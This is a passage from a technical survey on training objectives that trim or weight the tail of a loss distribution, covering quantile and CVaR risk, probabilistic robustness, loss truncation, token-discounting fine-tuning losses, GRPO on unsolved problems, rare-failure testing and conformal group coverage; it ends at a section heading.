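which is negative once $R_i$ is more than about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The learner then lowers its score by doing worse in environments where it already does badly. Eastwood and colleagues generally use a more flexible smoothing method, which puts a small bell curve around each loss. If the curves widen as the losses spread out, it can have a similar effect.

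In their largest test on photographs, the model identified animals from 182 species. Each camera trap was a separate environment, with 243 used for training and 48 new ones for testing. The table gives the test loss at several quantiles of the cameras, up to the worst camera.

| Training objective | Average | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.31 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
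| Quantile, $\alpha=0.25$ | 2.03 | 0.46 | 2.70 | 3.01 | 3.48 | 5.03 | 5.26 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=0.50$ | 1.11 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.71 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=0.75$ | 1.05 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 1.50 | 2.35 | 4.88 | 5.45 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=0.90$ | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

At $\alpha=0.9$, the ignored tenth of cameras did better than under the mean objective. At $\alpha=0.25$, where the target leaves out three quarters of the cameras, the median loss more than tripled, from 0.76 to 2.70. The loss at the 25% mark, which was the training target, was also slightly higher than under the mean objective. Each value in the worst-camera column comes from one camera out of 48, which may be why the values rise and fall as $\alpha$ increases.

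An experiment on molecules had 43,793 test environments. The worst loss fell from 16.04 with the mean objective to 15.46 at $\alpha=0.25$ and 7.16 at $\alpha=0.99$, while the average loss barely changed, from 0.051 to 0.054 and 0.053. The worst loss is again weak evidence, because an environment contained only 3.6 molecules on average.

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, $z_\alpha$ grows without limit and the spread dominates the score. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training then converges to the model with the lowest loss among those that do equally well in every environment. They illustrate this with handwritten digits in two colours. Colour indicated the right class 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. The digit's shape indicated the right class 75% of the time in every environment. A model trained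 the ordinary way relied on colour and classified 27.9% of test images correctly. The quantile method reached 71.4%, close to the 72.1% of a model that saw only grey images, but only 53.4% without some ordinary training first.

In this case, a model that uses only shape is less accurate in the common environments, the two used for training, than a model that uses colour, but it is protected against an environment that was absent from training.

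The authors also recommend reporting the whole set of quantiles, as in the table, because an average or a single worst case can mislead. Estimating those quantiles requires many test environments. The five popular benchmarks they used have only four or six each, so they could compare only averages. The quantile method scored 64.1%, and training on the mean scored 63.3%.

### A quantile over small changes to each input

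Image classifiers often fail when somebody changes the pixels of a picture so slightly that people cannot see it. Adversarial training protects against this by training on the most harmful change the learner can find for each image, usually at a cost in accuracy on unchanged images. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose to protect against most changes instead of all of them. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and a random change $\delta$, they minimise

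$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[q_{1-\rho}\big(\ell(h(x+\delta),\,y)\big)\Big],$$

where $h$ is the classifier, $q_{1-\rho}$ is the quantile over random changes and $\rho$ is the ignored fraction. Every image counts, but each may fail on a share $\rho$ of its possible changes.

They have a serious argument for ignoring that share. In a simple model with two bell-shaped classes in $d$ dimensions, the extra error from protecting against a share $1-\rho$ of changes shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ for any $\rho$ above zero, but does not shrink when $\rho$ is zero. When $d$ is large, almost all the extra error from protecting against every change therefore comes from a few rare ones.

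The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The fourth column gives the share of images that the model classifies correctly under at least 99% of random changes.

| Data | Training | Unchanged images | 99% of random changes | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | mean | 94.4 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
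| CIFAR-10 | probabilistic | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 84.4 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
| SVHN | mean | 94.4 | 89.4 | 2.7 |
| SVHN | probabilistic | 95.0 | 91.7 | 3.1 |
| SVHN | adversarial | 91.2 | 83.8 | 44.9 |
| MNIST | mean | 99.4 | 96.7 | 0.0 |
| MNIST | probabilistic | 99.3 | 98.5 | 26.0 |
| MNIST | adversarial | 99.2 | 98.3 | 94.5 |

Probabilistic training beats both alternatives on its own target on all three datasets. On photographs, it does about as badly as training on the mean in the part its objective ignores, which is the part an attacker seeks out. Robey and colleagues found that a smaller $\rho$ improves accuracy under attack but reduces it on unchanged images.

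The model fails under attack because the most harmful changes can be extremely rare among random ones. The training algorithm does put weight on the tail, since it replaces the quantile with CVaR over the worst share $\rho$ of random changes. But suppose one change in a billion fools the model, and $\rho$ is 1%. CVaR multiplies the weight of that change by 100, to one in ten million, and a learner that draws a few dozen random changes per image will almost certainly miss it.

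Whether the ignored fraction of changes matters depends on where the changes come from. Camera noise is unlikely to produce a one-in-a-billion change, so a user who worries only about noise loses little by ignoring it. An attacker will search for that change, so the ignored fraction is the main concern for a system under attack.

*It begins with a boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) shows that the original objective can fail to penalize a model for misclassifying the original image. Suppose each loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An image then counts as an error only if the model gets more than a share $\rho$ of its randomly changed versions wrong, so a mistake on the original image is not penalized if the model is right on nearly all the versions around it. Setting $\rho$ to zero does not help if the random changes are spread evenly, because a single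 point has no volume, so the chance of drawing exactly the original image is zero.

Their repair charges each image for whichever is larger, its own loss or the quantile:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max\big\{\ell(h(x),y),\;q_{1-\rho}\big(\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\big)\big\}\Big].$$

For right-or-wrong losses, this equals the ordinary error rate, which counts every misclassified original image, plus a penalty for correctly classified images that are too close to the boundary between classes. CVaR can also replace the quantile here.

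The flaw cannot have affected many test images in Robey and colleagues' experiments. Their model misclassified 6.2% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images, only slightly more than the 5.6% when trained on the mean, and some of those errors are ordinary mistakes. But the objective still permits the flaw, which might affect more images with a different model or dataset.

### Harm that was already there under the mean

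Vysogorets and colleagues analyse a small example in which minimising the average error gives two classes unequal error rates, even though the labels are clean and the classes are equally large. Each input is a single number, and the model chooses a threshold between the classes. One class is centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other at 1 with a standard deviation of 1. At the threshold with the lowest average error, −0.17, the model misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. Moving the threshold to −0.33 makes both error rates 9.1%, up from an average of only about 8.5%.

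If the objective ignores 10% of cases, every threshold with an average error of at most 10% has a trimmed error of zero, according to the formula that Agulló Antolín and co-authors derived. These thresholds run from about −0.42 to 0.11, and the wide class's error rate across them ranges from about 8% to nearly 19%. Minimizing the mean error already gives the wide class an error rate of 12.1%. Trimming allows any threshold in the range, whether it is better or worse for the wide class.

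In several of the experiments, most of the harm was already present under ordinary training. On COMPAS, the gap was 0.123 without trimming and 0.145 with it. On CIFAR-10, the mean-trained model already failed on 98.7% of images under attack, so probabilistic training could add very few failures. Roh and colleagues' mean-trained models had also learned from deliberately corrupted labels, so their gaps include damage that clean data would have avoided.

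On the medical images, by contrast, Co-teaching helped every class when all were of similar size. When the sizes differed, the small classes did worse with Co-teaching than with ordinary training on the same noisy labels, and that part of the harm comes from discarding examples by their loss.

Tail abandonment was also avoidable when few labels were wrong. The CDR method keeps every example and restricts which of the network's parameters can adapt to noise. With 20% of labels wrong and classes of very unequal size, its overall accuracy was 87.1%, close to Co-teaching's 87.6%, and it beat ordinary training in every class. With 50% of labels wrong, CDR's accuracy was only 60.8%, compared with 71.0% for Co-teaching, so there may still be a reason to discard the highest losses when labels are very bad.

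## Experiments with language models

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its usual loss on a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. It is 0.7 at a probability of one half, 4.6 at 1% and 13.8 at one in a million, so a few passages with very low probability can dominate training.

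### Dropping the least predictable headlines

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, trained a model to write headlines for news articles. They first read 300 of the human-written headlines in the training data and found that 35% contained facts missing from the article, such as the day of the week. A model cannot predict such facts from the article. The headlines containing them had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest, and made up more than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40.

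Loss truncation has three steps:

1. Train on all the data with the ordinary loss.
2. Keep a running estimate of the loss that a share $1-c$ of examples stay below.
3. Continue training, but skip every example above that level.

This is a trimmed objective, with $c$ as the ignored fraction. The first step is there because an example's loss is a poor indicator of its quality early in training. It also lets the model learn grammar from headlines that it will later skip.

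Kang and Hashimoto set $c$ to 0.6 for the headlines, so the method dropped 60 of every 100. If 35 of every 100 headlines contained unsupported facts, then at least 25 of the 60 dropped contained none.

The justification for trimming the loss is that the ordinary loss measures the wrong thing. Suppose a model reproduces 90% of human headlines perfectly and gives the other 10% a probability of zero. Its average loss is infinite, but its total variation distance from human writing, which measures how easily an ideal judge could tell the two apart, is only 0.1. That distance is the same whether the missing 10% is invented facts or accurate headlines about rare events.

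Crowd workers then rated how much of the information in each headline came from the article. The truncated model scored 3.79, the ordinary model 3.51 with its best decoding method, and the human headlines 3.63. But the truncated model's score also depended on a second filter, which generates many headlines and picks one from the tenth with the highest probability under the model, so it is unclear how much truncation alone improved factual accuracy. Truncation alone raised a separate quality score from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered diversity from 0.98 to 0.88. Adding the filter brought quality to 0.92 and diversity to 0.12.

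### Fine-tuning losses that discount unlikely tokens

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of the answers its designers want. The starting model already has expectations about the text, and some recent methods give less weight to tokens that contradict them. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compare losses of the form

$$f_\alpha(p)=\frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

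As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the loss becomes the ordinary $-\log p$, and at $\alpha=1$ it is $1-p$. The gradient that raises the model's raw score for the correct token has size $p^\alpha(1-p)$. For a token with a probability of 0.001, the gradient is about 1 under the ordinary loss and about 0.001 under $1-p$. At a probability of 0.9, the two are nearly equal, at 0.10 and 0.09.

The loss $1-p$ still counts every token, so it is not trimmed. It resembles a capped loss, because it never exceeds 1 and rises by only 0.001 when a token's probability falls from 0.001 to zero. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), a popular method, multiplies each token's ordinary loss by the token's current probability, which gives the same gradient as $1-p$.

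Li and colleagues also tried hard cutoffs. One version ignores every token with a probability below 0.2, so the loss threshold is fixed and the ignored fraction varies. Another ignores a chosen percentage of the least likely tokens. This is a trimmed objective, although its cutoff comes from the starting model and stays fixed during training.

The best loss depends on how well the starting model already predicts the training text. The table gives average accuracy in percent. In the puzzles, the model has to read words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters.

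| Task | Model | Mean starting probability | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary loss | $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Medicine | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |

The same model gained 14 points from the $1-p$ loss in maths and almost nothing in medicine. On the puzzles, training with $1-p$ lowered a measure of how closely the answers resembled the right ones from 45 before training to 10, while the ordinary loss raised it to 82. Three other models solved at most 1.3% of the puzzles under either loss, so the large difference in exact answers comes from one model.

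A more practical test used questions in seven low-resource languages, including Telugu, Yoruba and Zulu. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 7.1% accuracy before fine-tuning, 16.1% after fine-tuning with the ordinary loss and 11.5% with $1-p$. Although $1-p$ had done better on maths, it halved accuracy in Telugu from 5.0% to 2.5%, while the ordinary loss raised it to 13.3%.

Dropping the least likely tokens from training entirely improved results in maths. With a smaller model, most of the weakness of the ordinary loss came from the least likely 10% of tokens, and training on only the most likely 10% gave the best results. The advantage of the $1-p$ loss in maths also grew as model size increased from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters.

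The case for discounting unlikely tokens is stronger when some training labels are wrong. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a set of science questions that it already answered with 81.0% accuracy. With correct labels, accuracy rose to 91.0% under the ordinary loss and 86.2% under $1-p$, which discounts unlikely tokens. When they corrupted a small share of the labels, accuracy fell to 27.2% under the ordinary loss but still reached 85.0% under $1-p$.

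### Correct answers that are merely uncommon

Discounting can remove a minority of correct answers even when the labels contain no errors and the model has room for everything. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, show that if each step of DFT reaches its optimum, the probability of a continuation $v$ follows

$$p_{k+1}(v)\propto p_{\text{data}}(v)\,p_k(v).$$

Suppose 90% of the training examples continue a sentence in one way and 10% in another, and the model initially gives each continuation a probability of 50%. The rarer continuation has a probability of 10% after one step, 1.2% after two and 0.14% after three. In the limit, the more common continuation gets all the probability. With the ordinary loss, the rarer continuation's probability would stay at 10%.

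The loss $1-p$ also drives the probability of the rare continuation to zero, and does so more directly. Moving a little probability from the rare continuation to the common one lowers the loss in 90% of cases and raises it in 10%, so the average loss falls until the rare continuation has no probability left. *PriFT* (2026) tracked the tokens of one example during a real DFT training run and found that many tokens with a low initial probability stayed near zero.

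In one test of how fine-tuning affects the probability of unfamiliar facts, Heimann and Jacob (2026, *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*) replaced the doses in US drug labels with invented ones, which no model could have seen before, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the altered labels. Before fine-tuning, the model gave the tokens of the invented doses a geometric mean probability of about 6%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 34%, while DFT lowered it to about 1 in 75,000.

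When a token's probability falls from 6% to almost zero, its loss under $1-p$ rises only from 0.94 to 1, while its ordinary loss rises by more than eight points. Under $1-p$, even a small gain elsewhere can therefore outweigh the penalty for giving up the doses.

DFT failed to teach the new doses, and it also reduced the typical probability of the real doses from 43% to 0.2%, so the model had become bad at producing doses in general. The result was similar for altered housing statutes, where the taught values ended up less likely than before training.

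A third test used yes-or-no questions about real housing law for which the starting model was not confident in either answer. The score is the chance that the model ranks a question whose answer is yes above one whose answer is no, so guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.56 before training, 0.65 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.53 after DFT. The drop after DFT is within the variation between runs. DFT also made the model worse at recalling legal citations, while ordinary fine-tuning made it almost perfect at this.

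Part of the neglect was already there under the ordinary loss. In the housing data, the citations received 81% of the total weight because they are long, while the answers received only 5%. When Heimann and Jacob gave answers, citations and surrounding prose equal weight, the score on the questions rose from 0.65 to 0.76.

Some methods look for a middle course. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, argue that discounting unlikely tokens suppresses the new behaviour that fine-tuning is supposed to teach. They multiply the loss on a token with probability $q$ by

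$$q\,\Big[C-\log\frac{q}{1-q}\Big]_+,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. With their usual setting of $C\approx2.6$, a token at 1% gets 5.6% of the weight of a token at 50%. Under DFT it gets 2%, and under the ordinary loss the two get the same. They report better results than both in maths and coding, but the weight still shrinks to nothing for the least likely tokens. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) does the opposite and gives the most weight to the tokens that the starting model finds least likely.

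Teaching a model everything in the tail also has drawbacks. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) finds that training on unknown facts makes a model forget facts it knew. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), accuracy peaked at only 240 training examples, and with 1,920 examples, accuracy depended strongly on how well the model already knew the material. According to *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), DFT can beat ordinary training when the dataset is too small for its difficulty, but it has trouble fitting very complex data.

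Low probability alone does not distinguish a quirk of style from dense biomedical content, and *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that DFT suppresses unlikely tokens of both kinds.

### When every answer is wrong

Many language models also learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, such as maths or programming. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to a problem, and a checker gives each a reward $R_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A standard method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns each reward into an advantage,

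$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size.

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The denominator is zero too, but software normally adds a tiny constant to it, so the advantages are zero. The problem then produces no gradient, and the model learns nothing from it. The same happens when all eight are right, but in that case there are no wrong answers to correct.

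GRPO's objective is the average reward, without trimming, so solving a hard problem would raise it as much as solving any other. But the method estimates the gradient from a few attempts at each problem, and a group of attempts that all fail provides no information about how to improve. With eight attempts per group, every answer is wrong in 66% of groups for a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, and in 92% for one that it solves 1% of the time.

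When a rare success does occur, GRPO weights it heavily: a single correct answer in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65. For very large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a problem with success rate $p$ gets weight proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or to $p(1-p)$ in a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A problem with a 1% success rate therefore gets 20% of the weight of a problem with a 50% success rate under GRPO, and 4% under the variant.

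The same paper estimates that, in a large collection of maths problems, 44% give no gradient with groups of eight and 17% give none with groups of 64. The model always solved 7.2% of the problems and never solved 4.0%, so a larger group would not help with those. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds that the share of problems with only wrong answers has a strong negative correlation with performance across training checkpoints ($r=-0.86$). Weaker models fail more often in any case, so the correlation does not show how much the missing gradient harms performance.

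### Filtering out unsolved problems

A common response is to filter out groups whose rewards are all the same. *DSPO* (2025) writes the rule as

$$0<\sum_{i=1}^{G}R_i<G.$$

*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes DAPO as a variant of GRPO that tries more problems than it needs and trains only on those with mixed results. Skipping an unsolved problem doesn't directly remove any training signal, since its gradient was already zero. But the computing time then goes to problems that the model can sometimes solve, and the hardest ones remain unsolved.

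The alternative is to keep trying until there is at least one success and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts as

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1,$$

which is about 10 at a success rate of 10%, 100 at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. A team with a fixed computing budget has the same incentive as one with a coverage target, which is to spend it where success is cheap.

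Removing problems in advance comes closer to a trimmed objective. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* describes a method that periodically tests the current model on the training set and prunes problems that are trivial or intractable. The model doesn't attempt the pruned problems again until the next test, even if it has become able to solve them. Some problems should be pruned, such as those with a wrong answer in the answer key, which appear intractable even when the model solves them correctly.

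Some evidence suggests that targeted help works better than filtering alone. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) found that plain GRPO solved only about 35% of a hard set of problems within 16 attempts. It then gave the model the beginning of a correct solution and adjusted the length of that beginning until the model succeeded about half the time, which made many of the other training problems usable. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that the share of groups without a gradient differs greatly between kinds of task, and that MT-GRPO, which shifts effort between tasks to correct for this, substantially improved the worst one.

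### Extra weight on the lowest scores

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, change the objective itself so that it favours the problems where the model does worst. Scores here are rewards, so the tail is at the low end. If $q(u)$ is the $u$-quantile of the scores, their Mixed Value-at-Risk is

$$(1+\omega)\int_0^\alpha q(u)\,du+\int_\alpha^\beta q(u)\,du.$$

The experiments use $\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=0.8$ and $\omega=0.5$, which gives the lowest fifth of scores a weight of 1.5, the middle three fifths a weight of 1, and the highest fifth a weight of zero. This objective ignores the highest scores, whereas the objectives that cause tail abandonment ignore the lowest. It can do only limited harm to the scores it ignores, because a score that falls far enough leaves the highest fifth and has weight again.

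A single answer scores only 0 or 1, which is too coarse for quantiles. Ren and colleagues therefore put problems into groups of five. The model writes ten answers to each problem, and they shuffle these into ten bundles, each with one answer to each of the five problems. A bundle's score is the number of right answers in it, from 0 to 5.

Suppose the lower cutoff is a score of 1 and the upper cutoff a score of 4. Their formula gives these advantages:

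| Right answers in the bundle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | −4.5 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The first right answer in a bundle of five raises the advantage by 1.5, the next three raise it by 1 each, and the fifth does not change it. A bundle with no right answers still produces a gradient, which makes its wrong answers less likely.

Bundling can encourage the model to try something new, but it gives no information about what a right answer looks like. If the model has a small chance of solving a problem, making its wrong answers less likely also makes the right ones slightly more likely. If it has no chance, the advantages depend only on the other four problems in each bundle, and their effects on its different wrong answers cancel out on average.

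The main experiment trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on about 17,000 maths problems. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of problems the model solves in one attempt. DAPO was the strongest of five rival methods.

| Test | Problems | Before training | GRPO | DAPO | RiskPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.6 | 33.3 |
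| AMC | 83 | 32.5 | 56.6 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 59.8 | 79.2 | 78.2 | 81.8 |
| Minerva | 272 | 20.3 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 29.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 30.5 | 39.6 | 40.6 | 41.2 |
| Average | | 28.3 | 40.4 | 43.9 | 46.7 |

RiskPO came first on every test. It beat DAPO by 3.3 and 6.7 points on the two AIME competitions, but those gains amount to only one problem and two problems. On the two largest tests, it beat DAPO by 3.6 and 0.6 points. DAPO, which filters out unsolved problems, did better than GRPO on both AIME competitions, so the filter did not visibly hurt performance on difficult tests. However, DAPO differs from GRPO in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the filter's effect.

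Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Ren and colleagues plot it over the course of training for $k$ = 1, 8 and 16 on four of the tests. RiskPO's lead over GRPO widens as $k$ grows, and RiskPO solves some problems that GRPO never solves in 16 attempts. One would expect this pattern if the model had learned to solve new problems instead of becoming more reliable on old ones.

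The RiskPO experiments did not include separate scores for the hardest problems within each test. The nearest evidence comes from the training data, where the average reward was almost the same under RiskPO and GRPO, but the average over the lowest scores was clearly higher under RiskPO. RiskPO trains on that lower average directly, so the result shows that the objective works as intended but does not show that the gain carries over to the hardest new problems.

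Smaller experiments on easier maths test bundling and weighting separately. The full RiskPO method averaged 68.3%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. RiskPO averaged 67.2% without the extra weight on the lowest scores and 67.9% with that extra weight doubled. With one problem per bundle it averaged 65.8%, below GRPO, so the emphasis on low scores helped only when bundling allowed failures to produce a usable signal.

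## Rare high-stakes cases and what tests can detect

The harm a mistake can do does not depend on how often the input occurs. A medical chatbot may get thousands of questions about colds for every question about a fatal drug interaction, but it also gets unusual questions whose answers hardly matter. The ignored fraction can contain either kind of rare question, and we cannot tell which kind from the fraction's size.

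A small percentage can also be a large number of people. For a system with a billion users, 0.1% is a million. If each user asks 1,000 questions a year and the system fails on 0.1% of questions, there are a billion failures a year, and their effect depends on who gets them. If the failures are random, each user has one on average, and 37% have none. If they always fall on the same million people, those people get a wrong answer to every question, and everyone else gets none.

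When failures are random, asking again usually helps, since the chance of three failures in a row is one in a billion, but it does not help someone whose questions always fail. Concentrated failures are therefore worse when the harm builds up, for example when a translation service never works in someone's language. But if a single failure does all the damage, random failures are worse, because they affect about 632 million people instead of one million.

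Language models' failures often cluster on particular inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) changed the names and numbers in school maths problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. In a problem about juggling, 82% of one model's failures came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. In examples from two other models, a single value accounted for 86% and 81% of failures. Taking a majority vote among several answers removed random errors, so the remaining failures were even more concentrated. The models were small, and the results cover only problems on which they failed often enough to measure.

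### What a test without failures shows

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent tests all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. Drug researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect, and researchers can also apply it to subgroups. The true rate may be far lower than the bound.

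| Tests, all successful | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures per billion uses at that rate | Expected tests from a 0.1% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 | 10 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 | 1,000 |

A test set of 10,000 cases contains about ten from a 0.1% tail, usually between 4 and 17. If the model gets all ten wrong, its overall score falls by 0.1 percentage points, which is less than half the standard error of a score near 95%. If it gets all ten right, its failure rate on the tail could still be as high as 26%.

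The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and come from the inputs that users will send. Running each of 100 inputs 100 times does not count as 10,000 independent tests if failures depend on the input. The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If a grader catches only half of them, the upper bound doubles to $6/n$. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

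Measuring a low failure rate takes more tests than showing that it is below a given limit. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million random samples. On one of their problems, two models both scored above 99.9%, but one failed 0.025% of the time and the other 0.061%. In 1,000 tests, each would most likely have had one failure or none.

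### Estimating the average of the tail

CVaR over the worst share $\tau$ of $n$ cases averages only about $n\tau$ of them. Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, calls this number the effective tail sample size. For losses between 0 and $B$, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is proportional to

$$\frac{B}{\sqrt{n\tau}}.$$

With 10,000 cases and a 0.1% tail, $n\tau$ is 10. Ignoring constant factors, the error in the tail estimate is about 32% of the largest possible loss, compared with 1% for the ordinary mean. Estimating the tail as precisely as the mean would take 10 million cases. A single record can also change the tail estimate by up to $B/(n\tau)$, a tenth of the largest possible loss.

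Privacy protection makes the problem harder. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change a result, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. Mansouri proves that differential privacy adds an unavoidable error proportional to $B/(\varepsilon n\tau)$. With ten tail cases ($n\tau=10$) and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this term is as large as $B$, so the estimate is of little use.

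If the losses have no upper limit, a few enormous ones can dominate the average. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, instead fit a curve to all losses above a lower threshold $u$ and extrapolate:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}\approx u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the scale of the excess losses, $\xi$ measures how heavy the tail is, and $s$ is the share of losses above $u$ divided by the share in the tail being estimated. When the worst 5% of the 10,000 losses are used to estimate the worst 0.1%, $s$ is 50 and the estimate uses 500 losses instead of ten.

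The extrapolation is sensitive to the fitted curve. With $\sigma=1$, raising $\xi$ from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the estimate from 17 to 26 above the threshold. A lower threshold provides more data but biases the estimate, because the curve then describes the far tail less well. Troop and colleagues derive a correction for this bias, which allows a lower threshold.

### Average coverage and group coverage

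A model can abandon the tail even when the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction holds exactly. The guarantee is usually only for average coverage, because the method sets the width of every range from a single quantile of the model's errors on the calibration sample.

Suppose the prediction errors for a tenth of patients are all larger than those for everyone else. The 90% quantile then falls near the top of the majority's errors, so the prediction ranges contain the true value for nearly everyone in the majority and almost nobody in the tenth. This can happen even without the trimming of calibration data that Wang analysed. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

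A natural remedy is to require 90% coverage for every possible input $x$:

$$\Pr\big(Y\in C(X)\mid X=x\big)\ge 0.9,$$

where $Y$ is the true outcome and $C(X)$ is the range. Without assumptions about the data, this is impossible in any useful sense. If the inputs include a continuous measurement, such as exact blood pressure, the data contain nobody exactly like the next patient, so nothing in them rules out a wildly different outcome. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that any method meeting this requirement must produce ranges of infinite average length at almost every such input. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same impossibility in a different way, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar results for estimating the mean or median outcome at each input.

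Barber and colleagues then weaken the requirement to 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. A crude way to meet it is to raise the overall coverage to $1-0.1\delta$. Even if all the misses then fall in one group of size $\delta$, they affect only 10% of it. Their main theorem shows that, when the inputs are continuous, no method that meets this requirement can produce ranges more than 10% shorter on average than the shortest ones with overall coverage $1-0.1\delta$.

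The width of the ranges depends on how the errors are distributed. The table gives widths relative to ordinary 90% ranges. In the heavy-tailed case, errors twice as large are a quarter as common.

| Smallest protected group | Overall coverage needed | Width, normal errors | Width, heavy-tailed errors | Minimum calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 10% | 99% | 1.6 | 3.2 | 99 |
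| 1% | 99.9% | 2.0 | 10 | 999 |
| 0.1% | 99.99% | 2.4 | 32 | 9,999 |

With normal errors and enough data, protecting every 0.1% group makes the ranges only 2.4 times as wide, which might be acceptable in medicine. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the ranges may be too wide to use.

Much better guarantees are possible for groups that the designer names in advance. The simplest method takes a separate quantile of the errors in each group. If groups overlap, Barber and colleagues give each person the widest range required by any named group that contains them and is above a chosen size, and prove that this covers every such group. But the list of groups can't be too rich. If it can divide almost any collection of $2n+2$ points in every possible way, where $n$ is the number of data points, a slightly stronger form of the guarantee requires ranges as wide as those needed to protect every possible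 group.

Even a small group needs at least nine calibration cases for a finite 90% range. A 0.1% group in a sample of 10,000 has ten, which is barely enough, and its range has to be as wide as the largest of the ten errors. The guarantee is also only an average within each group. A 90% guarantee for patients under 25 allows the method to fail every time for a tenth of them, and it doesn't limit how far the true value can fall outside the range.

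### Searching for failures

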